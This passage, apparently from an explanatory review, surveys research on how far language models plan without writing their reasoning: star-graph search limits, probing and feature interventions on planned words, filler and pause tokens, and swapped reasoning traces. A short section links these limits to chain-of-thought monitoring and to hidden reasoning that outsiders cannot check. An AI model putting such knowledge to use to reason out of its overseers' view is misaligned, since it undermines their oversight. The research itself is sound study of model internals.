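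Saparov and colleagues altered parts of the network's input and attention to work out how it searched. For each place, the network keeps a set of places reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. The sets can double in reach at each layer, so six layers can cover far more than six steps.

But fewer training runs succeeded as the maps grew, and larger networks didn't help. The network struggled on larger maps even when it could write out its search one step at a time, which took only three or four layers. So a suitable training mix doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn to search.

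### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, argue that the two sets of results concern different abilities. A network may be able to execute a planning method in a forward pass, yet never discover that method in training. A network trained on a mix of shallow and deep problems can learn the short searches first and extend them. If every training problem has the same depth, it has to discover the complete method at once.

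To test discovery alone, Xu and colleagues trained each model on star graphs that all had the same branch length and number of branches. The model had to output only the first place, and the training gave it no information about the steps in between. If it beat guessing for at least one number of branches, the researchers started again from the untrained or pretrained model and trained it on branches one place longer.

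Guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect score. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model has latent planning capacity at depth m if, for at least one number of branches k (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10), its score is so high that guessing would reach it less than once in 100,000 tries. With ten branches and 100 test maps, 26 correct answers are enough.

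| Model | Training maps per run | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters, 8 layers) | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none; three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are OpenAI models. The small transformer was trained from scratch, while the Qwen models and GPT-4o were already language models before their training on the maps.

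The small transformer's skill drops abruptly from 1.00 at three steps with up to five branches to about zero at four steps with any number of branches. Quadrupling its layers to 32 made no difference, nor did adding attention heads or widening its vectors. During training it first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training maps. The large models went through the same two stages. They handled ten branches much better than the small one did, but could plan only one or two steps further despite having thousands of times more parameters.

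Xu and colleagues, Bachmann and Nagarajan, and Frydenlund report consistent results for small networks. Xu and colleagues contrast the small transformer's success at three steps with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. But Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest branches had four places beyond the centre, and the small transformer fails at that length too. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also noted that very short paths could be an exception. Without his changes, Frydenlund's small transformers also failed on maps with two branches of four places.

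A theoretical result supports the distinction between discovery and execution. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which each of k steps takes the previous step's result and looks it up. A transformer with about log₂ k layers can carry out the whole chain, but if it trains only on full-length chains, the data or computation it needs to learn the task grows exponentially with k. Adding shorter chains to the training data reduces this to a fixed power of k. The proof covers a broad class of learning methods that theorists use as a stand-in for neural network training, and it would explain why very large increases in scale add so few steps.

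The trained language models could also plan further ahead than they could learn to by training directly on longer problems. Xu and colleagues took the version of each model that had mastered its hardest problems and tested it on longer branches without further training. Qwen3-32B, trained at five steps, stayed above chance up to eight. Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues put the overall limit at eight steps, though they also report that GPT-4o, trained at five steps, managed four more, which would make nine.

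In many of the mistakes on longer branches, the model gave a place on the correct branch but too far out, like answering 1 instead of 5 on the example map. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models found the right branch but failed to trace it all the way back. A model trained at one depth may instead have learned to go back a fixed number of places. The models trained at four or five steps also did almost perfectly on shorter branches, which counts against this explanation. But Qwen2.5-7B was trained at three steps, the shortest length tested, so the simpler explanation remains possible for that model.

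The small transformer's attention also suggests that it works backwards from the goal. On the four- and five-branch maps that it could solve, its early layers attended to the goal and its later layers to places nearer the centre. Attention patterns alone can't establish what the network computes. Studies such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) look for plans in the activations.

In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the path back from the goal before answering. After about 20 training updates, all the Qwen models solved twenty-step problems almost perfectly. The small transformer also improved greatly, though it still failed with some larger numbers of branches. So the maps are easy for a model that writes out its steps. However, the control changed two things. Writing the path let the model do one lookup per token, and the training also supplied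 every correct step, whereas the latent version supplied only the answer.

The researchers partly separated the effect of the teaching from that of the written text by starting training with the full path written out, then removing its steps one at a time. The small transformer learned to solve six-step problems with two branches while writing only the answer, twice the depth it had discovered by itself. With three or more branches, it still could not get past three steps. So at least on the simplest maps, some of the gain comes from the teaching rather than the text.

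### How firm is the limit?

GPT-5.4 does detectably better than guessing at up to seven steps, but that is a low standard for a plan someone might rely on. With three examples in the prompt, its average skill was about 0.99 at four steps, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. Its reliable planning horizon on these maps is therefore closer to four steps.

The threshold can also understate a model's ability. Without examples, GPT-5.4 has an official capacity of five steps, and its average skill at six steps was 0.19. With ten branches, its score at six steps corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 100, and 26 would have raised its capacity to six.

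The comparison between models also isn't quite fair to GPT-5.4, because OpenAI doesn't let the public train it further. GPT-4o planned only four steps ahead with examples in the prompt and five after training, and no model did worse after training. GPT-5.4 might therefore plan more than seven steps ahead if someone could train it on the task.

GPT-5.4 normally reasons in text that the user can't see. Xu and colleagues turned this off with a setting that OpenAI provides, but outsiders can't check whether the setting stops all hidden reasoning. If some remained, seven steps would be an overestimate of how far the model can plan without writing. But its failure at eight steps suggests that the setting worked, since much smaller models solve twenty steps when they can write the path down.

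The trained models' limits may depend partly on luck and on the amount of training data. On five-step maps, Qwen3-32B solved those with four and five branches but did no better than guessing on those with two, three and ten. GPT-4o solved those with ten branches but failed on those with four. A real limit on planning depth probably wouldn't produce such a pattern. Saparov and colleagues found that identical networks often succeeded or failed depending on their random starting values, so repeating the training might raise some of these limits by a step. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 maps because of the cost, while the small transformer was trained on 100,000.

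Saparov's network trained on 883 million fresh examples, far too many to memorise. It could also attend to the whole list of roads in both directions, whereas a language model attends only to earlier tokens. Its success with mixed depths therefore had several possible causes. Frydenlund's networks trained on up to 100 million new maps and still failed at a single fixed depth, so fresh data alone is not enough. But some of them succeeded once he listed the roads of each branch in order from the centre outwards, which suggests that attending only to earlier tokens causes part of the difficulty.

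It is also unclear how closely star graphs resemble other planning problems. Xu and colleagues regard them as the cleanest and easiest case, so they see failure on them as a bad sign for latent planning in general. Frydenlund, by contrast, argues that the task is hard to learn because it is so minimal that it has no easier parts to learn first. The shape of a map can affect how well transformers learn. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned almost perfectly whether places on a grid were connected, but generalised poorly on maps made of separate chains.

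Frydenlund's argument seems stronger for large language models, because their ordinary training data contain problems of many depths. Xu and colleagues say their results support overseeing models through their chains of thought, because models have to write out complex plans. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that models rarely discover a long planning method when their only feedback is whether the final answer is right. They don't show that a model will need to write out a long plan if it has already learned shorter plans of the same kind.

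These tests used the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-6 Astra may have a higher limit on star graphs if Greenblatt's impression of it is right, though mathematical skill does not measure search depth.

### Combining remembered facts

In all these tests, the map is in the context window. A model may also have to combine facts it learned in training, which researchers call multi-hop recall. Wang, Nichani and colleagues give an example that combines facts from the prompt with one from training. The prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks on what day John plays. The model has to recall from training that a quarterback is a football player. If the prompt contains none of the facts and the model must answer immediately, it has to retrieve one fact and use it to find the next in the same forward pass. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024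 study of such two-step questions by Balesni, Korbak and Evans as evidence that this is hard for models.

Yet a network can do very well on a star graph it has memorized. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained a transformer to memorize every road in one enormous star graph, along with the complete routes to some of the endpoints. Given an endpoint whose route it had not been taught, the transformer could produce the route from the centre, including the first place, without writing out a search. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had failed on much smaller maps that were in the context window.

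Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by how the network stores the map. It learns vectors for the places that reflect how far apart they are on the whole map, including places that never appeared together in training. To find the first place, it can look for the neighbour of the centre whose vector is closest to the goal's. This takes roughly a single comparison, whereas a network that stored each road as a separate fact would have to look up one road after another.

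To help the network, the researchers taught it each road in both directions, which proved important on large maps, and added pause tokens, which carry no information but give it extra passes before it answers. They describe their results on recall in natural language as mixed. Still, the network had already stored facts about one fixed map in its parameters during training, whereas with a new map in a prompt it has only a forward pass to work out how the places relate.

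## What plans can be found inside a model's activations?

The star-graph tests measure planning by a model's answers. A correct first step shows that the network linked the goal to the centre, but not whether it represented the whole route or found a shortcut. Researchers therefore also look for plans in the activations, the vectors a model computes as it runs. Most of these studies test whether a model has chosen a later word before it writes the words leading up to it.

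### Reading future words from one vector

A probe is a small model trained to read a given piece of information from another network's activations. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used probes and related methods to measure how much a single vector reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The vector at "in" must help produce "New", because that token comes next, but it might also contain information about "York" and "City".

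Simple probes predicted the token after next slightly better than a baseline that used only how often tokens follow one another. The researchers got much better results by moving the vector into a run of GPT-J on unrelated input and letting the model continue from there. In the best version, the unrelated input was a set of ten vectors trained to bring out the information. The model produced the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the baseline. Accuracy was highest for vectors from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read from the last layer.

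These figures come from text that was fairly easy to predict, because Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The second run also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" as input when it had to produce "York". Still, the gap to the baseline suggests that the vector held some information about later tokens.

### Why a readable word may not be a plan

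Pal and colleagues did not call this planning, though some later studies treated similar results as evidence of it. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen object to that inference in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many tokens ahead, even though writing the series takes no planning.

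A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. If a story begins beside a pond, a probe might learn to predict a frog from the pond before the model has chosen any animal. Testing whether the model uses the information requires a causal intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activations had held the model's choice, the model should have switched to that other animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and usually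 the original animal still appeared.

The model can still attend to the rest of the prompt when it reaches the animal, so it may not choose the animal until then. The sentences fit this explanation, since a description like "small, curious" would suit many animals besides a fox. But Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if a model stores its choice in several places, an intervention has to change all of them.

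### A rhyme chosen before the line

Replacing a whole vector is a crude intervention because the vector mixes many kinds of information. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activations as a long list of features. Almost all the features are zero at any moment, and ideally each stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a given set of activations in this way. A transcoder instead uses features to imitate a feedforward step, predicting the step's output from its input. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and can then suppress or strengthen it.

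Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a transcoder with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed its features for Texas and activated features for California, it answered Sacramento. So the model had worked out the state and used it to find the capital, without writing the state down.

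Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated these candidates, and the "rabbit" features later helped produce the word. The researchers had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

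To test this, the researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green". This affected the final word only when done at the line break, several tokens before that word. According to Hanna and Ameisen, such interventions also changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they fit the new ending.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not plan in the others, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features. They also say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. The couplet therefore shows that a model can plan a rhyme, but not how often models do so.

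### Why "an" comes before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions for latent planning (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study). In forward planning, a model internally represents a later word, at least two tokens ahead, and this representation causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. For example, given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later write it for that reason. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so only the forward planning condition holds.

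English articles provide a simple test of both. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "a" or "an" before it names the profession. "An" is correct only because the next word is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet generate such descriptions, then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the resulting 458 descriptions, 105 of which needed "an".

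In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". They strengthened features that promoted "accountant", and these activated features that promoted "an". When the model had answered correctly, setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Strengthening random features had no such effect. The interventions made little difference when the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is more common and the model writes it by default.

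The accounting features' effect on the probability of "an" became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed during the intervention, so most of the effect must pass through other features, such as those for the article. They also argue against the possibility that the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase, because models choose the right verb in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where a stored phrase is much less plausible.

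The ability grew with model size. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion did better, and the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. On the dog problems, the smaller models could work out the later number but still chose the wrong verb, writing "there are 1 dog". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had planning features, and strengthening these features helped, but few of them were active when the models got "an" wrong.

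The ability also did not carry over well to Spanish. When the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Even where the mechanism worked, the models were planning for a word only two tokens away.

### Couplets without much preparation

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for longer plans like Claude's, using 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, but it did little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, it activated features that mark an approaching line ending. These features made it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two words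 too early.

Researchers tested forward planning by changing the models' features at the end of a couplet's first line. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those from a different couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the features that controlled the ending usually represented a sound rather than a particular word.

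To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared the line written under this intervention with the original line. They removed the last word from each and had the model finish both while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have done better with it, but it did about equally well with both. Although the intervention had changed some of the words in the middle of the line, the new words didn't lead up to the new ending.

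There were some exceptions over short distances. In one couplet, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this while the models continued ordinary stories. Even with the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the chosen word, made sense and included a suitable lead-in.

They suggest that backward planning is harder to learn because each situation needs its own mechanism. Preparing for "accountant" means choosing the article "an", while preparing for a rhyme may mean rewriting a whole line. During training, teacher forcing also supplies the correct "an" whatever the model predicted, so the model never has to continue from a badly prepared sentence. Reinforcement learning might create more pressure to plan, because the model then continues from its own text. These explanations are plausible, but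 the experiments did not test them.

Researchers can also change a rhyme without sparse features. *What's the plan?* (2026) averages activations for different families of rhyming words and uses these averages to steer the model at the line break or the last word of the first line. This method makes it easier to compare many models, and the paper applies it to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

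### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. But the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. In Claude, by contrast, suppressing the "rabbit" features had changed the ending to "a powerful habit". Two models can therefore both produce a rhyme even if only one planned it.

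Nainani and colleagues set two criteria for a planning feature. First, the feature must promote a later token when researchers translate it directly into the model's vocabulary. Second, suppressing it at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the output. They call it improvisation when a feature matters only immediately before the token it promotes.

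The researchers applied the criteria to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. One problem asked for the largest number that a list of digits could form. Before the model wrote "digits", a feature was already promoting "sort", which the model needed for the command to sort the list. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a program that began differently, never sorted the digits and failed its tests.

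The criteria are less demanding than Hanna and Ameisen's test on couplets. Changing the next token often changes the rest of a program, and a later token may disappear for that reason alone. The criteria don't check whether the tokens in between prepared for the later one.

One of the reported cases is also hard to accept as planning. The program needed a formula for tetrahedral numbers that contains n + 2, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. Each position can attend only to earlier text, so at "find" the model had read only that it should write a function to find something, and it couldn't yet have planned a formula. The sorting example is more convincing because the model had read the whole problem before the feature became active.

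The version of Gemma without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It had planning features too, but some promoted the wrong token. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training improves existing plans and does not create the ability to plan, though 24 problems and one small model are limited evidence.

### How far plans reach, and the routes not taken

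In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) avoid probes because a powerful probe may learn to work out an answer that the model itself never computed. They instead measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They first compress groups of activations into a limited number of codes, then count how often the codes for two groups occur together. Because the results depend partly on this compression, they compare values only within the same experiment.

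Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on path-finding. In the grammar task, the activations from before the output contained more information about the first output token than about any later one, and about a fifth as much about the token ten positions after it. On maps with two places between the start and the goal, the activations contained more information about the second place than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network may work backwards from the goal. The difference could also arise because the second place is next to the goal and so takes only one lookup to find.

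Each map had two correct routes and one false one. After a network wrote one correct route, the researchers measured how much information its earlier activations held about the other. On the short maps, networks with ordinary training held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the false one. On maps with four places between start and goal, the ratio was 1.45. So the networks kept some information about routes they didn't write, but the researchers didn't change the activations to test whether the networks used it to compare routes.

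The result on the longer maps is especially weak evidence of planning, because the networks with ordinary training completed only 60% of routes correctly. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' sample problem, three roads appear to leave the start, and two of them lead to the goal. If the other maps are similar, a network could be right about two-thirds of the time by following a road chosen at random. Networks trained to predict several future tokens at once reached 85%, with a ratio of 1.82.

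### When an answer becomes readable

All these studies look for plans before or during ordinary output. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that ran the star-graph tests, looks for them during a chain of thought. At each token of the chain, a probe called Tele-Lens tries to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. The researchers used it on Qwen3-32B and on a smaller model that they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason about the study's tasks.

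The twelve tasks were of three kinds:

- Three tasks had explicit steps, such as counting digits, deciding whether two places lie on the same loop of roads, and finding the largest sum in a list under certain rules.
- Five tasks involved mathematics or logic, from school word problems to competition questions and puzzles.
- Four tasks mainly tested knowledge or reading, including general knowledge questions and questions about long passages.

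The clearest result came from the parity task, in which the model must determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. For the digit 7 in the sequence 7, 3, 7, 7, 1, 7, the count after five digits is 3, which is odd, but the last 7 makes it 4, so the answer is even. A model that writes out the count can update it one digit at a time.

The probe could not predict the answer until the model had counted the last digit. Before then, its score stayed between 0.49 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, even when only one digit was left. Afterward, the score rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the beginning, so the models could have looked ahead to the last digit. Apparently they did not, or the probe could not detect it.

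A failed probe can't prove that information is absent. But the models also did little better than chance at parity when they had to answer without a chain of thought, which suggests they hadn't worked out the answer internally. Similarly, in the loop task, the answer became readable only after the chain had traced a complete path or loop.

On knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression rather than a plan, because on almost all tasks these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without any written reasoning. Even so, when the probe was confident, they had the model skip the chain of thought and answer immediately. Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the questions in one general knowledge test and never on parity. Its average accuracy across all tasks fell by 0.03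 percentage points.

The probe could also predict the length of the reasoning on parity, but it may have done so from the length of the input rather than from a plan, since longer sequences take longer to count. Its predictions were much less reliable on the loop task, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two places.

### Preparing a word without working out the answer

Claude's rhyme is compatible with the parity result because a word can be chosen many tokens before it appears without taking many dependent steps to choose. At the line break, Claude already had the sound and subject of the first line, which were enough to suggest "rabbit". Later passes could attend to that choice until the word appeared. A longer second line would put more tokens between the choice and the word, but wouldn't necessarily make the choice harder.

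When a model counts digits one by one, each count depends on the previous one, so the model has no final answer to store in advance unless it can calculate it another way. A network could in principle add up many digits in parallel, but transformers have trouble learning to do this for parity.

The same difference appears when a model is asked for the fastest route from A to F on the map. The model can represent F in its activations from the start because the question names it, and this may influence how it begins its answer. It can do this before comparing the routes and finding that the fastest one goes through C and takes 9 minutes.

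A model's activations may also encode what kind of text it will write without encoding the result. On parity and the loop task, the probe could predict tokens further ahead than on most other tasks, because the written steps followed a regular pattern. The model trained on these tasks could therefore prepare to count the next two digits while the answer still depended on the counting.

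## Is it the text that helps, or only the extra computation?

When a model working on the route map writes "D is 9 through B and 7 through C, so 7", the sentence could help it in three ways. The extra tokens, whatever they are, give the network more positions to compute at before it answers. The written 7 feeds an intermediate result back into the first layer, so later passes can build on it. The meaning of the words may also guide the next step, as it would for a person. To separate these explanations, researchers replace reasoning with meaningless tokens, cut it short or swap it, and train models on reasoning that belongs to other problems.

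### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give a model extra computation without adding information about the problem. Pause tokens do the same, though developers often add them as a special symbol during training. If a model answers better after a row of dots, the gain must come from the extra computation.

In 2023 experiments, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on ordinary question-answering and maths tests. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) investigated whether a transformer could learn to use them. In its main puzzle, 3SUM, the model is given a list of codes and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero.

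The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on ten million of these puzzles. On lists of twelve three-digit codes, it scored 100% with dots. Without dots it scored 66%, which is close to guessing, even though that version had trained for five times as long.

The dots help because the model can use each one to process a pair of codes. In one layer, it attends from the dot to the two codes and adds them. In the next, it searches for a third code that cancels the sum. At the final position, it checks whether it found one at any dot. Twelve codes make 66 pairs, and the network can process them all in parallel.

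To check whether the network used the dots for this computation, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained network except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The network had about twice as many dots as pairs, so 60% is slightly more than one dot per pair, which is roughly what the method requires.

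In a second puzzle, the information needed to decode the input came only at the end of the list, so the model couldn't start work while reading. Repeating the list as filler gave the model places to do the decoding. Its best score with this filler was 93.6%, compared with 78.7% when it answered immediately and 95.1% when it wrote out the decoded list.

But the networks had to be trained to use filler. Half of the 3SUM training examples spelled out the pair sums in text. Networks trained only on dots scored about 71% on lists of fourteen codes, no better than without dots. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on the last also failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. Since most human reasoning has that serial form, Pfau and colleagues thought current language models were unlikely to benefit from filler.

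### Filler in large models

Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that combine three facts. They tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer.

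| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to Mozart's age at death | 54%, 72% | not reported |
| Add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Give the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Each row describes one example from a larger set. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. As expected, filler before the question didn't help, since those positions can't attend to later text.

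Brauer and colleagues translated the activations at the dots into the models' vocabulary. When a model had to add two facts, the first number was readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing.

The researchers also copied the stored vectors at the dots from one problem into another. On the single-fact task with 100 dots, this moved the first problem's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of answers to the second. The model gave that answer only 13% of the time, so the dots influence the result but don't fully determine it.

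### Why dots add width but not depth

Every dot is known in advance, so a model can process a thousand of them in a single forward pass. Writing a result such as "7" makes it available to the first layer, but a dot carries no result. The longest chain of dependent steps therefore still has to fit into the model's layers, however many dots there are.

In circuit terms, a polynomial number of dots makes the circuit wider but leaves its depth constant, so the transformer stays within TC⁰. Under the usual conjectures, it still can't solve the road problem on maps of every size. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that pause tokens add some power when numeric precision is fixed. Transformers then need pause tokens to solve everything in AC⁰, and a polynomial number is enough. When precision grows with the length of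 the text, transformers with pause tokens can solve everything in TC⁰, but nobody has proved that they need the tokens to do so.

London and Kanade also prove that, however many layers a fixed-precision transformer has, a deeper one can solve problems that the shallower one can't solve with any polynomial number of pause tokens. Unlike the limit for the road problem, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

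They tested the benefit of width on parity, which a shallow network can compute in parallel. Without pause tokens, a two-layer transformer's accuracy fell to chance by 100 digits. Letting every position attend to the whole sequence kept accuracy near-perfect up to about 200 digits, and pause tokens helped even more. But the networks learned only when training included hints, such as whether the sequence contained at least ten ones.

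DeepSeek's improvement on the equations is consistent with these limits. Each equation needs the result of the one before, but the chain has only about four steps, and the model has about 60 layers. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with and without dots, but were spread over more positions with dots. When the model reasoned in words, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They caution that this is a visual comparison on one task. It suggests that the dots gave the model more positions for a calculation that already fitted into one pass.

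### Cutting reasoning short and swapping it

Experiments with filler show that extra positions can help, but they don't measure how much of the benefit of ordinary reasoning comes from those positions. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens of reasoning, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192.

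Extra computation alone could explain that rise, so the researchers also replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. Reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Shuffled and random tokens hurt accuracy less. The content of the text therefore affects how well these models perform, and the wrong content may mislead them.

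This doesn't separate stored results from meaning, because all the replacements removed both. Before the cut, the original reasoning may also have stated an answer that the model could copy. The star-graph experiments come closer to isolating stored results, because models that wrote only a list of places, with no explanation, could solve maps they otherwise couldn't. Brauer and colleagues also cite a study by Zhu and colleagues of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It found that intermediate values in the text affected the answer and that trained vectors could store those values instead. In these cases the models needed the values, but not necessarily sentences around them.

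### Training on traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the text even has to concern the problem. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before the path, most of the models wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each point, A\* explores the cell n with the lowest value of

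f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) estimates the number still needed by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. The trace lists each cell as the algorithm adds it to the list of candidates or finishes with it, along with both numbers.

For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the training problems, so each maze kept its own correct path, but the trace before that path came from a different maze. Every model trained on 500,000 examples.

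| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths on similar mazes | Correct paths in caves made by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Mazes without loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Mazes without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | From the same maze | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

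The irrelevant traces worked at least as well as the correct ones in all these comparisons. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, the models trained on loop-free mazes reached 99.5% with swapped traces and 89.6% with correct ones.

Even models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct path after an invalid trace. On loop-free mazes of ordinary difficulty, 97.7% of correct paths followed a valid trace. In a separate experiment with a smaller training set, the share was 51.8% on the longest problems. For the models trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. One illegal step invalidates a trace that may run to thousands of tokens, so some invalid traces could have been nearly right. The swapped traces are stronger evidence because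 they contained no information about the maze.

One explanation is that models benefit from a consistent pattern in their training data, as *Position* (2025) also suggests. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. This fits the idea that a mixture of relevant and irrelevant traces is harder to learn from than either kind alone.

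The swapped traces may also work as filler. A model can't learn anything about the maze from them, but they give it thousands of extra positions at which to analyse the maze before it writes the path. Training another model with the traces replaced by an equal number of dots would test this. The extra computation doesn't seem to adapt to new problems. For the model trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, trace length closely followed difficulty on similar mazes (a rank correlation of 0.98), but not on mazes with randomly placed walls (0.02).

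The path is also text, so the experiment doesn't show that written state is unnecessary. A model writing the path can read its earlier moves, just as the walker on the grid could write down the current location.

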